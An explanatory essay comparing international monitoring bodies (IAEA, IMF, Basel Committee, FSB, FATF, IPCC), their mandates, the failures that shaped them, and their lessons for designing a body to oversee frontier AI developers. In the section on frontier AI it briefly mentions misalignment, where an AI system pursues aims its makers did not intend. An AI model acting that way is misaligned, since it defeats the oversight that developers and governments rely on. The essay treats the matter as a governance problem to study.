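# International bodies that monitor financial and technological risk: mandates, membership, powers, and their use for frontier AI

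## What an international monitoring body is, and which ones exist

An international monitoring body is an international organisation or committee that watches a risk and reports on it. Some of these bodies also write rules, and a very few can act against a government that breaks them. The risks they cover include bank failures, money laundering, nuclear weapons and climate change. In recent years researchers and governments have asked whether frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, needs such a body too. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketches four possible institutions and names existing bodies as precedents for each.

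The precedents for an AI monitoring body do very different jobs. People who want "an IAEA for AI" have inspectors in mind, while those who want "an IPCC for AI" are thinking of a panel of scientists who review research papers. The organisations are easier to compare once these jobs are separated.

### Five functions

Watching a risk means looking for problems whether or not anyone has broken a rule. At the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together the financial authorities of the larger economies, the Standing Committee on Assessment of Vulnerabilities looks for systemic risk, the risk that a failure spreads beyond the firm or state where it began and damages a whole system. When the committee finds a weakness, a second committee works out what regulators might do about it. The FSB says its decisions are not legally binding, and it relies on persuasion and on pressure among its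 members.

Setting standards is a separate job from monitoring. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a standard-setting body in which regulators agree common rules that each country then puts into its own law. Its best-known rule, from 1988, required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Capital is roughly the money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer. A bank with 100 billion dollars of assets after this weighting therefore needed 8 billion of capital. Under the Committee's *Charter*, its decisions have no legal force, but according to the Committee's own history, virtually every country with internationally active banks adopted the 8% rule, including non-members.

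Verifying compliance means checking what a state or company declares against independent evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear material through its safeguards. A state declares what material it has and where. Inspectors then compare the operator's books with the state's reports, check the inventory, take environmental samples, and install seals and cameras so they can tell at the next visit whether anyone has moved anything. If the state has accepted an agreement called an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can also look for material the state never declared. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's figures for 2025: nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals checked.

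The IAEA does not itself penalise states that break the rules. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how enforcement worked in the case of Iran. An Iranian opposition group exposed a secret nuclear programme in 2002. IAEA inspectors then found Iran in violation of its treaty obligations, the agency reported the case to the UN Security Council, and the Council imposed sanctions. The Council in turn relied on national governments to apply them. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering, has a milder arrangement. It lists high-risk countries and calls on its members to check business with those countries more closely and, in the worst cases, to take counter-measures, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary from Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA.

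The last function is building scientific consensus, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the standard example. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to write its reports, and thousands more comment on the drafts. The writers review published literature rather than doing new research, and they use a fixed vocabulary to state how certain each finding is. IPCC (2024) calls the results "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive", meaning that the writers may analyze the consequences of an option but do not tell governments to choose it.

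People use "monitoring" to mean both watching for danger and verifying that somebody kept a promise, so the two are easy to confuse. Even if everybody keeps the promise, dangers it does not cover can grow. Banks entered the financial crisis of 2007–09 with too little liquidity, that is, too little cash and too few assets they could sell quickly. The Basel Committee added a minimum liquidity ratio only afterwards. An inspector who had only the capital rule to check could have passed a bank that was about to run out of cash.

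The AI literature does not always separate monitoring from enforcement. Ho and colleagues list eight functions for international AI institutions. None is called risk monitoring; the closest is building consensus on opportunities and risks. Their "monitor compliance" function covers both audits and licensing. But a body that can refuse a licence can stop a company from doing something, which is enforcement, and governments will probably bargain much harder over that power than over a right to audit.

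### Why governments delegate the watching

Governments have their own regulators and intelligence services, but they may still want an outside body to monitor risks, partly because those risks can cross borders. A bank may have its head office in one country and a branch in another, with a supervisor in each who sees only part of the business. One of the Basel Committee's first aims was that no bank should escape supervision in the gap between them. Its first major paper, the "Concordat" of 1975, set out how the two supervisors should share responsibility.

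Ho and colleagues make a similar argument about AI. People can use an AI product from another country, and accidents or misuse can have effects across borders, so a government that regulates its own companies strictly may still fail to protect its own population. Governments have accepted at least the premise that AI risks cross borders. Wasil and colleagues report that more than 20 governments, including the United States and China, agreed at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature".

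The other part is distrust. The United States and Iran signed an interim peace accord in June 2026. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) quotes the response of the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi: "Intentions are not enough." Before the conflict, the agency had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Iran had not told the agency how much of its enriched uranium had survived American and Israeli attacks, or where it was. A third country would have had little reason to accept either side's account of that stock, but more reason to trust inspectors who could check whether their old seals were still intact.

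The Biological Weapons Convention is the usual example of a treaty without inspectors. Its members rely on information they volunteer to one another, and no organisation is responsible for checking it. The Soviet Union joined and ran a secret weapons programme anyway, which came to light only when defectors revealed it. This is only one case, and a determined government might have fooled inspectors too (an opposition group, rather than inspectors, revealed Iran's nuclear programme). Wasil and colleagues still count the lack of verification as a main weakness of the treaty, and that seems right.

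States do not always need an organisation to monitor each other. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, did so directly under the START treaties on nuclear arms, using satellites, site visits and a joint commission that decided by consensus. This can work for two parties but scales badly. The 191 states that had safeguards agreements with the IAEA in force in June 2025 form more than 18,000 pairs, and most of those states could not afford to inspect even one of the others. With a common inspectorate, each state deals with one inspecting body instead of with every other state.

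It does not remove the need for consent. Russia stopped American inspections in 2022 and suspended its part in the treaty the next year. According to Kelly's report, Iran's deputy foreign minister said two days before Grossi spoke that there were no plans to let IAEA inspectors in.

### Six bodies that recur

Four of the bodies that designers most often borrow from are in finance. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) replaced the smaller Financial Stability Forum in April 2009, and the G20, the group of the largest economies, endorsed its charter that September. The Swiss National Bank's page *Financial Stability Board* lists its members as central banks, supervisors and finance ministries, together with international organisations and standard-setting bodies. One of those members is the Basel Committee. The central bank governors of ten countries set it up at the end of 1974, and it now has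 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. These are central banks and bank supervisors, so most of the people who agree a standard in Basel will also apply it at home.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is the largest of the four. Forty-four countries founded it in 1944, and it now has 191 members, about 3,100 staff and the capacity to lend roughly 1 trillion dollars. The IMF calls its monitoring "surveillance". Its *Factual Statements* explain that economists visit each member country, usually once a year, to collect data and talk to officials. They then report to the IMF's Executive Board, whose views go back to the government. The Bretton Woods Project (2018), a group that scrutinises the IMF and the World Bank, points out that members must take part in these consultations but need not follow the advice.

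The leaders of the G7 countries and the president of the European Commission created the FATF in July 1989. They invited eight further countries for their expertise, and the group's first report made 40 recommendations for changing national law and practice (FATF 1990). The FATF now lists 38 member jurisdictions and nine regional bodies in its wider network. Russia's membership has been suspended since February 2023.

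These financial bodies rely on one another. The FSB and the IMF run joint exercises to give early warning of crises. FSB members also undergo peer review, in which the other members examine one member's conduct, using existing IMF and World Bank assessments.

The IAEA, founded in 1957, is an autonomous organisation within the United Nations system. It had 178 member states in 2024 and has a 35-country Board of Governors. More states have safeguards agreements with the IAEA than are members. Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988. Its members are governments, which take the major decisions, while scientists write the reports.

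| Body | Founded | Members | Subject | Main function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | 1944 | 191 countries | Economies and exchange rates | Watching a risk (also lends) |
| IAEA | 1957 | 178 states (2024) | Nuclear material | Verifying compliance |
| Basel Committee | 1974 | 45 institutions, 28 jurisdictions | Banks | Setting standards |
| IPCC | 1988 | 195 countries (2024) | Climate science | Building scientific consensus |
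| FATF | 1989 | 38 jurisdictions, one suspended | Money laundering and terrorist financing | Setting standards, with pressure to comply |
| FSB | 2009 | Financial authorities and international bodies | The financial system as a whole | Watching a risk |

The last column includes no enforcement in the full sense. Where such enforcement happens, the Security Council or individual member states carry it out.

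### What makes frontier AI hard to watch

A handful of companies train frontier models, and most of them are American or Chinese. At first sight this makes the job easier than the IAEA's. A body with ten developers to follow does not need 24,000 seals. The trouble is that so few governments have authority over those developers that the refusal of one could remove a large part of what the body exists to watch. Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be "highly difficult", though they thought that the great powers might share an interest in safety. (Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which are developers themselves.)

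The number of models to monitor is small only at the frontier. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs 100 million dollars to train today would cost 10 million in two years and 1 million in four. A body that monitors only the most capable models will therefore always have a short list, but if it monitors every model with a particular dangerous capability, the list will grow until it is unmanageable. Whoever designs the body needs to know which of these two groups its mandate covers.

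International bodies also work slowly compared with AI development. Basel II, the Basel Committee's second set of capital rules, took almost six years to prepare, and an ordinary public consultation on a Basel standard lasts about 90 days. The IPCC opened its current round of assessment in July 2023, and developers have replaced their best models several times since. Ho and colleagues doubted that an international organisation could set AI standards that keep up with the technology. Verification is also harder because a test result for one model may not hold for its successor, whereas a seal on a container of uranium means the same thing a year later. AI capability also has no agreed unit of measurement, while uranium can be measured in kilograms.

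The biggest difficulty is probably that companies hold most of the evidence. The IPCC's method relies on a large public literature, and Ho and colleagues warned that a scientific commission on AI would have limited research to draw on. The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI, which faces the same problem. Ho and colleagues also expected outside safety researchers to struggle to get adequate access to the models. Bank supervisors can demand a bank's books under national law before they share information with supervisors abroad. A government with no such power over an AI developer can bring little to an international meeting beyond what the developer has chosen to tell it.

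Companies have reasons to disclose little, and some of these reasons are good. Disclosure can reveal trade secrets, and the United States rejected a proposed inspection method for the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect proprietary information. AI is also hard to inspect selectively. A model that speeds up drug discovery may also be able to design a dangerous chemical, so inspectors cannot separate civilian models from military ones and examine only the military ones.

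### The order of the decisions

The designer of a monitoring body first has to decide which lapse it should repair, meaning the failure of regulation or oversight that gives governments a reason to create it. The lapse determines what belongs in the mandate, the written statement of what the body is to do and what it may not do, and how strong a founding instrument (a treaty, a UN resolution, a summit declaration or a charter) the mandate requires. The designer then settles the membership and voting rules, since whose cooperation the body needs depends on the mandate. Only then can the designer tell what information the body can get, and from whom. How the body assesses a risk and how much it publishes depend on that information and the terms on which it was provided. Getting anyone to act on the findings is the last step in practice, but a designer who doesn't plan for it until the end may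 find that the mandate has already ruled it out.

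## Finding out which failure the body must repair

Giving a body new powers after a failure helps only if the lack of those powers was the problem. Even so, people tend to start by proposing inspectors, licences or fines. When a bank collapses and its supervisor has done nothing, the supervisor may have had no right to examine the bank, or it may have had the right but believed the managers. More legal powers would help in the first case but do little in the second.

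### Four lapses and the power each calls for

Most of the failures behind today's monitoring bodies involve one or more of four lapses.

| Lapse | What happened before the failure | Power that would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authority | The risk grew where no regulator had a legal right to look or intervene | Jurisdiction over the activity, given to a named authority |
| Scattered information | Several authorities each held a piece, and nobody put the pieces together | A right to collect and pool what they hold, with staff to analyse it |
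| Silence | Someone knew, and kept it back or denied it | A duty to disclose, with independent checks on the answers |
| Ignored warnings | Someone gave a warning, and those able to act did too little | A duty to respond, with deadlines, publicity or referral to a body that can impose penalties |

To identify which failure occurred, a designer can reconstruct when the evidence first existed, who had it, whom they told, what the recipient could legally do, and what the recipient did. This history shows where the process failed, often in more than one place. The designer can then ask, for each proposed power, whether anything would have gone differently if it had existed a year before the failure.

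### Herstatt and the Basel Committee

Bankhaus Herstatt, a small bank in Cologne, lost heavily on currency trading, and the German banking supervisor withdrew its licence on 26 June 1974. Banks in other countries then delayed their payments to one another. Norman (2015) traced this chain reaction through the Bank of England's files in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt*. A common reading is that the failure exposed a lack of coordination among national supervisors (for example, in The Conversation's *Banking's future depends on learning lessons from the past*).

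The dates do not fit that reading very well. The German government gave them two months later in a reply to parliamentary questions, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Zusammenbruch des Bankhauses I. D. Herstatt* (1974). On 24 March 1972 the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, recorded a tip from Switzerland about Herstatt's large currency positions. It contacted the bank and learned nothing definite. The supervisor heard similar rumours from the summer of 1973 and raised them several times with the managers, who denied taking risks. Herstatt himself pointed to an internal limit of 25 million marks on open positions (currency bets not offset by an opposite trade). In February 1974 foreign central bankers at a meeting in Basel told the Bundesbank's president, Karl Klasen, that Herstatt was dealing on a very large scale. The supervisor asked the bank's auditors to examine the currency business closely,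 and they found nothing wrong. When the bank collapsed four months later, its known losses were 470 million marks, almost nineteen times the supposed limit.

So the warning did cross the border, at least twice, and the supervisor had the authority to act on it. German law allowed it to order a special audit, but in February it only asked the auditors the bank had appointed to pay particular attention to currency dealing in their ordinary yearly audit. That audit showed that currency trading had jumped from 9% of the bank's ordinary income in 1972 to 57% in 1973. The supervisor received the report on 18 June, eight days before it closed the bank. Of the four lapses, this was mainly silence by the managers, and then a weak response to warnings. The remedy would have been for the supervisor to send its own people to check the trading books.

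The central bank governors who met in Basel that July spent much of their time on other problems. In *Report on the BIS Governors' Meeting*, Wallich (1974), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, records that Klasen absolved the German authorities of responsibility. Authority was missing in the case of consortium banks, which several banks own jointly. The Bank of England's governor, Gordon Richardson, said that he saw no way to assign responsibility for rescuing them.

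Information was also scattered, though Herstatt was a poor example of this. German banks had been opening subsidiaries in Luxembourg, and *A Lost Game of Bank Bargains* (Kemmerer, 2023) uses archival records to show that the Bundesbank was losing track of them by September 1972. When the Bundesbank demanded monthly balance sheets, Luxembourg's banking commissioner cited bank secrecy. A compromise in April 1973 gave the Bundesbank data only on business between Luxembourg and Germany, so it still did not see a Luxembourg subsidiary's loan to an American company outside Germany.

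In December 1974 the governors set up the body that became the Basel Committee. According to Wallich (1974), in *Report on BIS Meeting*, its objective was to exchange information rather than to harmonise national practices. The governors did give it one specific task. They asked it to pay particular attention to "the need for an early warning system", in the words of the mandate that Goodhart (2011), in *External and foreign exchange issues*, reprints. The subject was on the agenda of all five meetings in 1975, and the members found that they were unwilling to build such a system. (It would presumably have obliged each supervisor to tell foreigners about the weak banks in its own charge.)

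The Committee was a reasonable response to real gaps between supervisors. But it probably would not have saved Herstatt, because exchanging information does not help when the information is a false denial.

### From the Asian crisis to the Financial Stability Board

A currency crisis spread from Thailand across East Asia in 1997. In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund that had borrowed heavily, nearly failed, and its creditors rescued it at the prompting of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The next month the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors asked Hans Tietmeyer, then president of the Bundesbank, what new arrangements the financial system needed.

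Tietmeyer (1999), in *International Cooperation and Coordination in the Area of Financial Market Supervision*, identified scattered information as the main problem. He reviewed nine international organisations and committees that each watched some part of finance, including the IMF, the Basel Committee, and groups for securities, insurance and payment systems. None of them, he wrote, had "the breadth of information or the capacity" to assess evolving risks completely. He also found that some authority was missing, because threats could come from financial firms that nobody supervised, "notably major highly leveraged institutions". That description fits LTCM, though he wrote only of "recent events" and named neither the fund nor Asia.

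Tietmeyer thought "sweeping institutional changes" were unnecessary. He proposed a Financial Stability Forum in which the existing bodies would meet, at first twice a year, with a small secretariat in Basel. It would have 35 seats. Each G7 country would fill three, with people from its finance ministry, central bank and supervisory authority, and the international organisations and committees would fill the other fourteen. The Forum first met in April 1999.

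The Forum was well suited to fixing scattered information but did much less about missing authority, since it could only assess whether unregulated firms needed regulation and leave its members to regulate them. Helleiner (2013), in *Global Financial Governance & Impact Report 2013*, finds that in practice it played "a very low key role" between 1999 and 2007, and describes its mandate as very general and its activities as often obscure. By 2007 its country members were the G7 and five other financial centres. It could not make any of them follow its advice, and the international standards it promoted were voluntary.

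During the financial crisis of 2007–09, the G20 leaders called for a larger Forum in November 2008 and replaced it with the FSB in April 2009. The FSB had what it calls a broadened mandate, along with a charter, more members, and a commitment from those members to undergo peer review.

The Forum's vague mandate and lack of leverage seem to explain its failure better than its narrow membership does, because they meant that nobody in the Forum had to look for a risk like the one in American mortgages or answer for ignoring it. Narrow membership was still a real defect. Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea, where the Asian crisis had been worst, were not members, and governments are less willing to apply standards that others wrote. But the crisis of 2007 began in the American mortgage market, and the American authorities had taken part since the first meeting. Adding Brazil and India would have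 added little to what the Forum knew about that market. Even the explanations from mandate and leverage are uncertain, since the IMF had a firmer mandate and far more staff, and it did not give clear warnings before 2008 either.

Helleiner regards the FSB as still "remarkably toothless", but its peer reviews address the right failure. If a member ignores advice, other members can now say so in a published report, which gives members slightly more reason to follow it.

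### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave IAEA inspectors much wider rights in Iraq than they had ever had, and they found a large secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency had been inspecting Iraq for years, but according to the Congressional Research Service (2017), the programme had gone "virtually undetected" by its annual inspections. Some of the work took place at Al Tuwaitha, a research centre where Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. Iraq used other buildings there for secret experiments, including separating plutonium.

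*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) explains how this was possible and describes three of the four lapses. The IAEA lacked authority because routine inspections covered only agreed points inside declared facilities. Iraq also had no firm duty to report a new plant until 180 days before it brought in nuclear material, so it could legally build one almost to completion in secret. Information was scattered because foreign suppliers that had sold Iraq specialised equipment had no duty to tell the IAEA, and the agency assessed each facility separately instead of the country as a whole. Other governments, as well as Iraq, stayed silent. In the year before the war, some member states were intercepting Iraq's purchases for a secret uranium enrichment project but did not give the agency evidence of it.

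Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that it would have helped if the governments had told the agency of their suspicions. At least one government suspected the site at Al Tarmiya, where Iraq was building an enrichment plant, but an intelligence tip alone might not have justified an inspection there. In this case the lapses depended on one another, because a tip might have led nowhere if the agency had no practical way to visit the site.

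The agency already had, on paper, much of the authority it seemed to lack. Iraq's safeguards agreement, like those of other states, covered all nuclear material in peaceful use, declared or not, and let the agency ask for a "special inspection" beyond the routine ones. Governments negotiating the model for these agreements in 1970–71 had rejected a proposal to confine inspections to material that a state reported. In practice, however, inspectors checked what states declared, and special inspections came to seem too confrontational to use.

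The IAEA's members therefore repaired the system in two steps, which is a good model for a designer. They first made the changes that existing agreements allowed. From 1992 they required states to report the designs of new plants earlier, and in 1995 the Board accepted environmental sampling wherever inspectors already had access. Inspectors wipe surfaces and analyse the particles, which can reveal undeclared work nearby. For the remaining changes, the members wrote a new legal instrument, the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it must describe its nuclear activities much more fully, including work that involves no nuclear material, and must let inspectors into any building on a declared site. The agency can also ask for access elsewhere when something in the state's account is inconsistent.

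States join the Protocol voluntarily, which is its main weakness. The Congressional Research Service counted 129 protocols in force by October 2017. Rosenthal and colleagues counted six non-nuclear-weapon states, including Iran, that had more than one nuclear facility and had not adopted the Protocol as of March 2009.

The IAEA had a different problem in North Korea, where its monitoring worked but the response to its findings failed. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single operation. The IAEA's samples indicated several operations, and American satellite images showed what looked like two disguised waste stores. The agency's head, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of the two sites, and North Korea refused. The Board reported the refusal to the Security Council, which failed to make North Korea comply. More inspection rights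 on paper would have changed little without an effective response.

### Repairing the last failure

Designers who start from a recent disaster often build a body that would have prevented exactly that disaster. The Basel Committee's early history looks like a series of such repairs. Its Concordat on shared supervision dated from 1975. Banco Ambrosiano, an Italian bank, collapsed in 1982. The Italian authorities moved its business to a new bank to protect Italian depositors, but disclaimed responsibility for the obligations of its Luxembourg subsidiary. SUNS (1992), citing a UN study, reports that the Committee revised the Concordat in 1983 to address the weaknesses people now saw in it.

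The next gap became public in 1991, when regulators closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which had operated in many countries with no single supervisor responsible for the whole bank. A year later, the Basel Committee issued *Minimum standards for the supervision of international banking groups* (1992), under which a home-country regulator was to supervise each international group as a whole. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law journal article, judged that the standards did not significantly improve regulation and still had gaps that banks could use. In 1996, twenty-one years after the Concordat, the Basel Committee was still proposing ways around the remaining obstacles to supervising whole groups.

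The Financial Stability Forum is a clearer case. Tietmeyer had asked for broad monitoring of the financial system. But Helleiner says that after the Asian crisis, the G7 governments cared most about getting countries everywhere to adopt international financial standards, which they hoped would make crises less likely. The next crisis started in the United States, which had the largest financial markets.

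The last failure is a reasonable one to repair, because it is the one that is documented and that voters and ministers want dealt with. Some repairs also prove useful later. But if a body describes the failure too narrowly, the remedy will fit only one incident. "Inspectors could not enter the other buildings at Al Tuwaitha" suggests a right to enter buildings on declared sites, whereas "Inspectors checked only what the state had declared" suggests a right to look for undeclared activity wherever there are signs of it. The IAEA's members mostly used the second description, so the Protocol also covers sites far from any declared facility. DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, notes that major parts of Iraq's programme were at such sites, where the old measures would probably never have found them.

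Describing the failure broadly also has a drawback, because it requires states to give up more, which they bargain over. The IAEA once proposed that states report both imports and exports of nuclear equipment. The final Protocol requires routine reports of exports only, and its equipment lists leave out goods that also have non-nuclear uses.

### Whether it takes a disaster

Every repair described so far followed a failure that governments could not ignore. Some people conclude that strong international bodies come only after disasters. Before a disaster, a monitoring body imposes certain burdens for speculative benefits, and the states or companies it would constrain can resist it. A disaster makes the benefits clearer and weakens the resistance. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the factors that helped the Additional Protocol included members' shared alarm about Iraq and the defeated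 country's inability to influence the talks. Helleiner suggests that the FSB's weakness may last until "one more major crisis".

The IAEA is a counterexample to the claim that such bodies are created after disasters. When it opened in 1957, nobody had caught a state turning a civilian nuclear programme into a weapons programme. It can fairly be said to have followed the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, but if a disaster twelve years earlier and of a different type counts, almost any body can be said to follow one. The model agreement for safeguards on all of a state's nuclear material is a better test. Governments negotiated it between June 1970 and March 1971 to carry out a new treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, without a new nuclear disaster prompting them. It gave inspectors real powers over declared material, and Rosenthal and colleagues report no significant diversion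 of such material under it, but it also contained the compromises that Iraq later exploited.

Finance offers weaker examples. The European Commission planned common banking regulation and supervision in the 1960s and early 1970s, and Mourlon-Druol's *Banking Union in Historical Perspective* finds that this project was not a response to a crisis. The euro area got a single banking supervisor only in 2014, after its debt crisis. This suggests that governments can plan without a crisis but may need one before they hand over power.

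Disasters do not reliably produce strong bodies either. The FSB was created after the worst financial crisis since the 1930s, but its decisions are not binding. The exposure of the Soviet biological weapons programme did not lead to an inspectorate for the Biological Weapons Convention. People who argue that disasters are necessary for creating strong bodies tend to count the bodies that followed disasters and leave out the disasters that did not lead to one.

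A visible failure makes intrusive powers easier to obtain, especially when a proposal is ready, though there are too few cases to quantify the effect. The formal talks on the Additional Protocol took only nine months, from July 1996 to April 1997. Rosenthal and colleagues attribute that speed to the five years of legal study, field trials and consultation before the talks. Their review, which the US government funded, also gives much of the credit to American leadership. The value of such preparation is a reason to found a body with limited powers early and let its staff work out what stronger powers would involve.

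### Which lapse frontier AI resembles

The designer of a body for frontier AI has to diagnose the failure largely in advance, so the diagnosis rests partly on analogy. There is some reason to suspect each of the four failures.

The argument that authority is missing rests on how few governments have any power over a developer. The rest are much like the governors who could not say who was responsible for consortium banks. But states where developers are based can pass laws that bind them, and states with large markets can set conditions for anyone who wants to sell there. If such a state chooses not to use its power, an international body cannot make up for that.

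Information about AI risks may also be scattered. Wasil and colleagues note that many countries have set up AI safety institutes to measure these risks. Each institute knows most about the models it has tested, and each developer knows more about its own near misses than about its competitors'. If models from three companies had the same fault, a body that pooled the reports would notice it sooner than any of the three. But pooling helps only after companies have handed over their data, whereas Tietmeyer could assume that bank supervisors already had theirs.

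That suggests silence is the failure to repair. A developer usually learns what its model can do before anyone outside does, and it may be selective about what it tells them. But developers publish a good deal about the risks of their own models without any international duty to do so, and being selective is far less serious than the flat denials of Herstatt's managers. Each of the four lapses also requires somebody to have had the evidence, whereas a frontier model may have a dangerous ability that nobody, including its developer, has yet thought to test for. A duty to disclose would not uncover such an ability, so a body would need its own testing staff, or money for research, to find it.

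Governments already have general warnings about AI. More than 20 of them acknowledged at the 2023 summit that AI could cause harm through misuse or through misalignment, where a system pursues aims its makers did not intend, and the chair of the FSB added a warning in 2026. If governments are ignoring such warnings, another body that issues the same kind will not help much. Experts also disagree about how large the risks are and when they will arrive. The central bankers who spoke to Klasen in 1974, by contrast, could name the bank. A government that hears that a particular model failed a particular test can act on that information, and will find it harder to explain later why it did nothing.

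Silence looks like the failure to repair first, mainly because it makes the others harder to repair. Developers hold the evidence, and unless they share it, there is little to pool and warnings stay general. This reasoning does not depend on proof that developers are hiding a danger. The Herstatt case suggests that a right to ask questions will not be enough and that the body will also need a way to check the answers. The diagnosis could be wrong. If developers disclosed everything they knew and governments still did nothing, the body would face the problem the IAEA had with North Korea, which better information would not solve.

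## Choosing the legal basis and writing the mandate

If a treaty gives a monitoring body the right to question states and check their answers, a state that refuses to answer breaks international law, whereas under a non-binding charter like the FSB's it breaks only a political commitment. The founding document also affects how soon the body can start work and how easily its members can correct the text later.

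### Four founding instruments

| Instrument and example | From proposal to operation | Legal force | Amendment | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty: IAEA | 3 years 7 months (December 1953 to July 1957) | Binds the states that ratify it | Two-thirds vote, then acceptance by two-thirds of all members | Written notice, after the first five years or on rejecting an amendment |
| UN General Assembly resolution: UN scientific panel on AI | 11 months from agreement in principle to the resolution (September 2024 to August 2025) | Recommends to states | A new resolution, by vote | No membership to leave |
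| Summit declaration plus charter: FSB | 5 months (November 2008 to April 2009); charter in September 2009 | None | Consensus of the members | At any time |
| Agreement among regulators: Basel Committee | 7 months (July 1974 to February 1975) | None | Approval by the governors and heads of supervision who oversee it | No rule |

Drafting took up most of the time needed to create the IAEA. President Eisenhower proposed the agency on 8 December 1953, according to the IAEA's *History*. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, then presented a draft to a conference in New York. The 81 nations there approved it unanimously on 23 October 1956 (IAEA Bulletin, *Milestones in the History of the IAEA*, 2016). Ratification took only another nine months.

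Two provisions of the Statute, the IAEA's founding treaty, are worth copying. The first is that the Statute took effect only once eighteen states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. This meant the agency would start with most of the countries it needed, without giving any one of them a veto. The second set up a Preparatory Commission on the day the Statute opened for signature, which could hire staff, borrow from the UN and plan the first year's budget while governments were still ratifying.

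The informal bodies started sooner, partly because they built on existing arrangements. The FSB took over the Financial Stability Forum's work, and the governors who created the Basel Committee were already meeting in Basel. A new charter-based body for AI, with no predecessor, would probably need more than five months to start.

The difference in amendment is larger. In October 1999 the IAEA's General Conference approved a change to Article VI, which governs the composition of the Board. The change needed acceptance by 120 states as of June 2025, and 68 had accepted, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* adds Niger and Senegal, which makes 70. Eight states accepted between January 2022 and April 2026, or about two a year, so the remaining fifty would take another 25 years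 at that rate. Only three amendments have ever come into force, in 1963, 1973 and 1989, and the IAEA's *Statute* page shows that all of them concerned the same article. By contrast, the BIS's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision endorses revised liquidity standard* announced a new Charter for the Basel Committee in January 2013 as one item among several from a single meeting. (The BIS, or Bank for International Settlements, is the central banks' own bank and houses the Committee.)

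But an informal text is easy to change only while the members agree. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate their controls on exports of arms and dual-use technology, also works by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the arrangement's control lists on its own.

A General Assembly resolution requires neither ratification nor consensus. The Assembly used one, resolution 79/325, to found the UN's scientific panel on AI. A majority can pass a resolution over a large state's objection, but the Assembly can only make recommendations to states. It could create a body to monitor frontier AI even if the countries where developers are based objected, but those countries would have no legal duty to give that body information.

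### What a treaty adds

Even a treaty body may need a state's consent twice, first to membership and then to inspection. Joining the IAEA, for example, does not by itself open a country to inspection. Under Article XII of the Statute, inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" they need, but only for the agency's own projects or where the parties have asked for safeguards. States give that further consent in their safeguards agreements.

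Once a state has consented to a legally binding agreement, refusing to cooperate can breach international law. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance with its safeguards agreement (IAEA, 2026). Article XII of the Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If members disagree about what the Statute means and cannot settle the dispute by negotiation, it goes to the International Court of Justice unless they choose another method. By contrast, an FSB member that withholds information breaks no law, and no court could hear a complaint about it.

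Founding a body by treaty does not necessarily make it much harder to leave. The IAEA's Statute lets a state withdraw by written notice, though the state still owes its budget contribution for that year and must meet any commitments it made under agency projects. On paper, this is not much harder than leaving the FSB, which has no founding treaty.

### The FSB's Charter, clause by clause

The FSB's current *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) took effect on 19 June 2012, the day the G20 leaders endorsed it. Article 2 gives the FSB ten tasks. The FSB assesses weaknesses in the global financial system and reviews what regulators should do about them, promotes the exchange of information, monitors markets, and advises on how to meet regulatory standards. It reviews and coordinates the work of the standard-setting bodies. It sets guidelines for supervisory colleges, where the supervisors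 of one international bank meet, and supports planning for cross-border crises. It runs early-warning exercises with the IMF and uses monitoring, peer review and disclosure to promote members' compliance with their commitments. The tenth task is anything else the members agree on within the Charter's framework.

The verbs in the FSB's mandate limit its powers. It may assess, advise, promote, support and coordinate, but no task lets it demand a document from a bank or require a government to change a rule. For instance, the task to "promote information exchange" gives its staff a reason to ask for data but doesn't entitle them to receive it.

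In return, member jurisdictions commit under Article 6 to pursue financial stability, keep their financial sectors open and transparent, implement international financial standards, undergo periodic peer reviews, and take part in monitoring what they have agreed. The FSB reports periodically on how well they keep these commitments.

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Almost any government can argue that it is pursuing financial stability, but everyone can see whether it has undergone a peer review. The promise to implement standards falls in between, because the article lists no standards and sets no dates. The Basel Committee's Charter is better drafted on this point. Committee members commit to apply its standards at home "within the pre-defined timeframe established by the Committee", so a monitor can at least report when a member misses a deadline.

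Article 23 reads, "This Charter is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations," so the word "commit" in Article 6 has only political meaning. The original charter of September 2009, the FSB's *Financial Stability Board Charter*, already contained that sentence.

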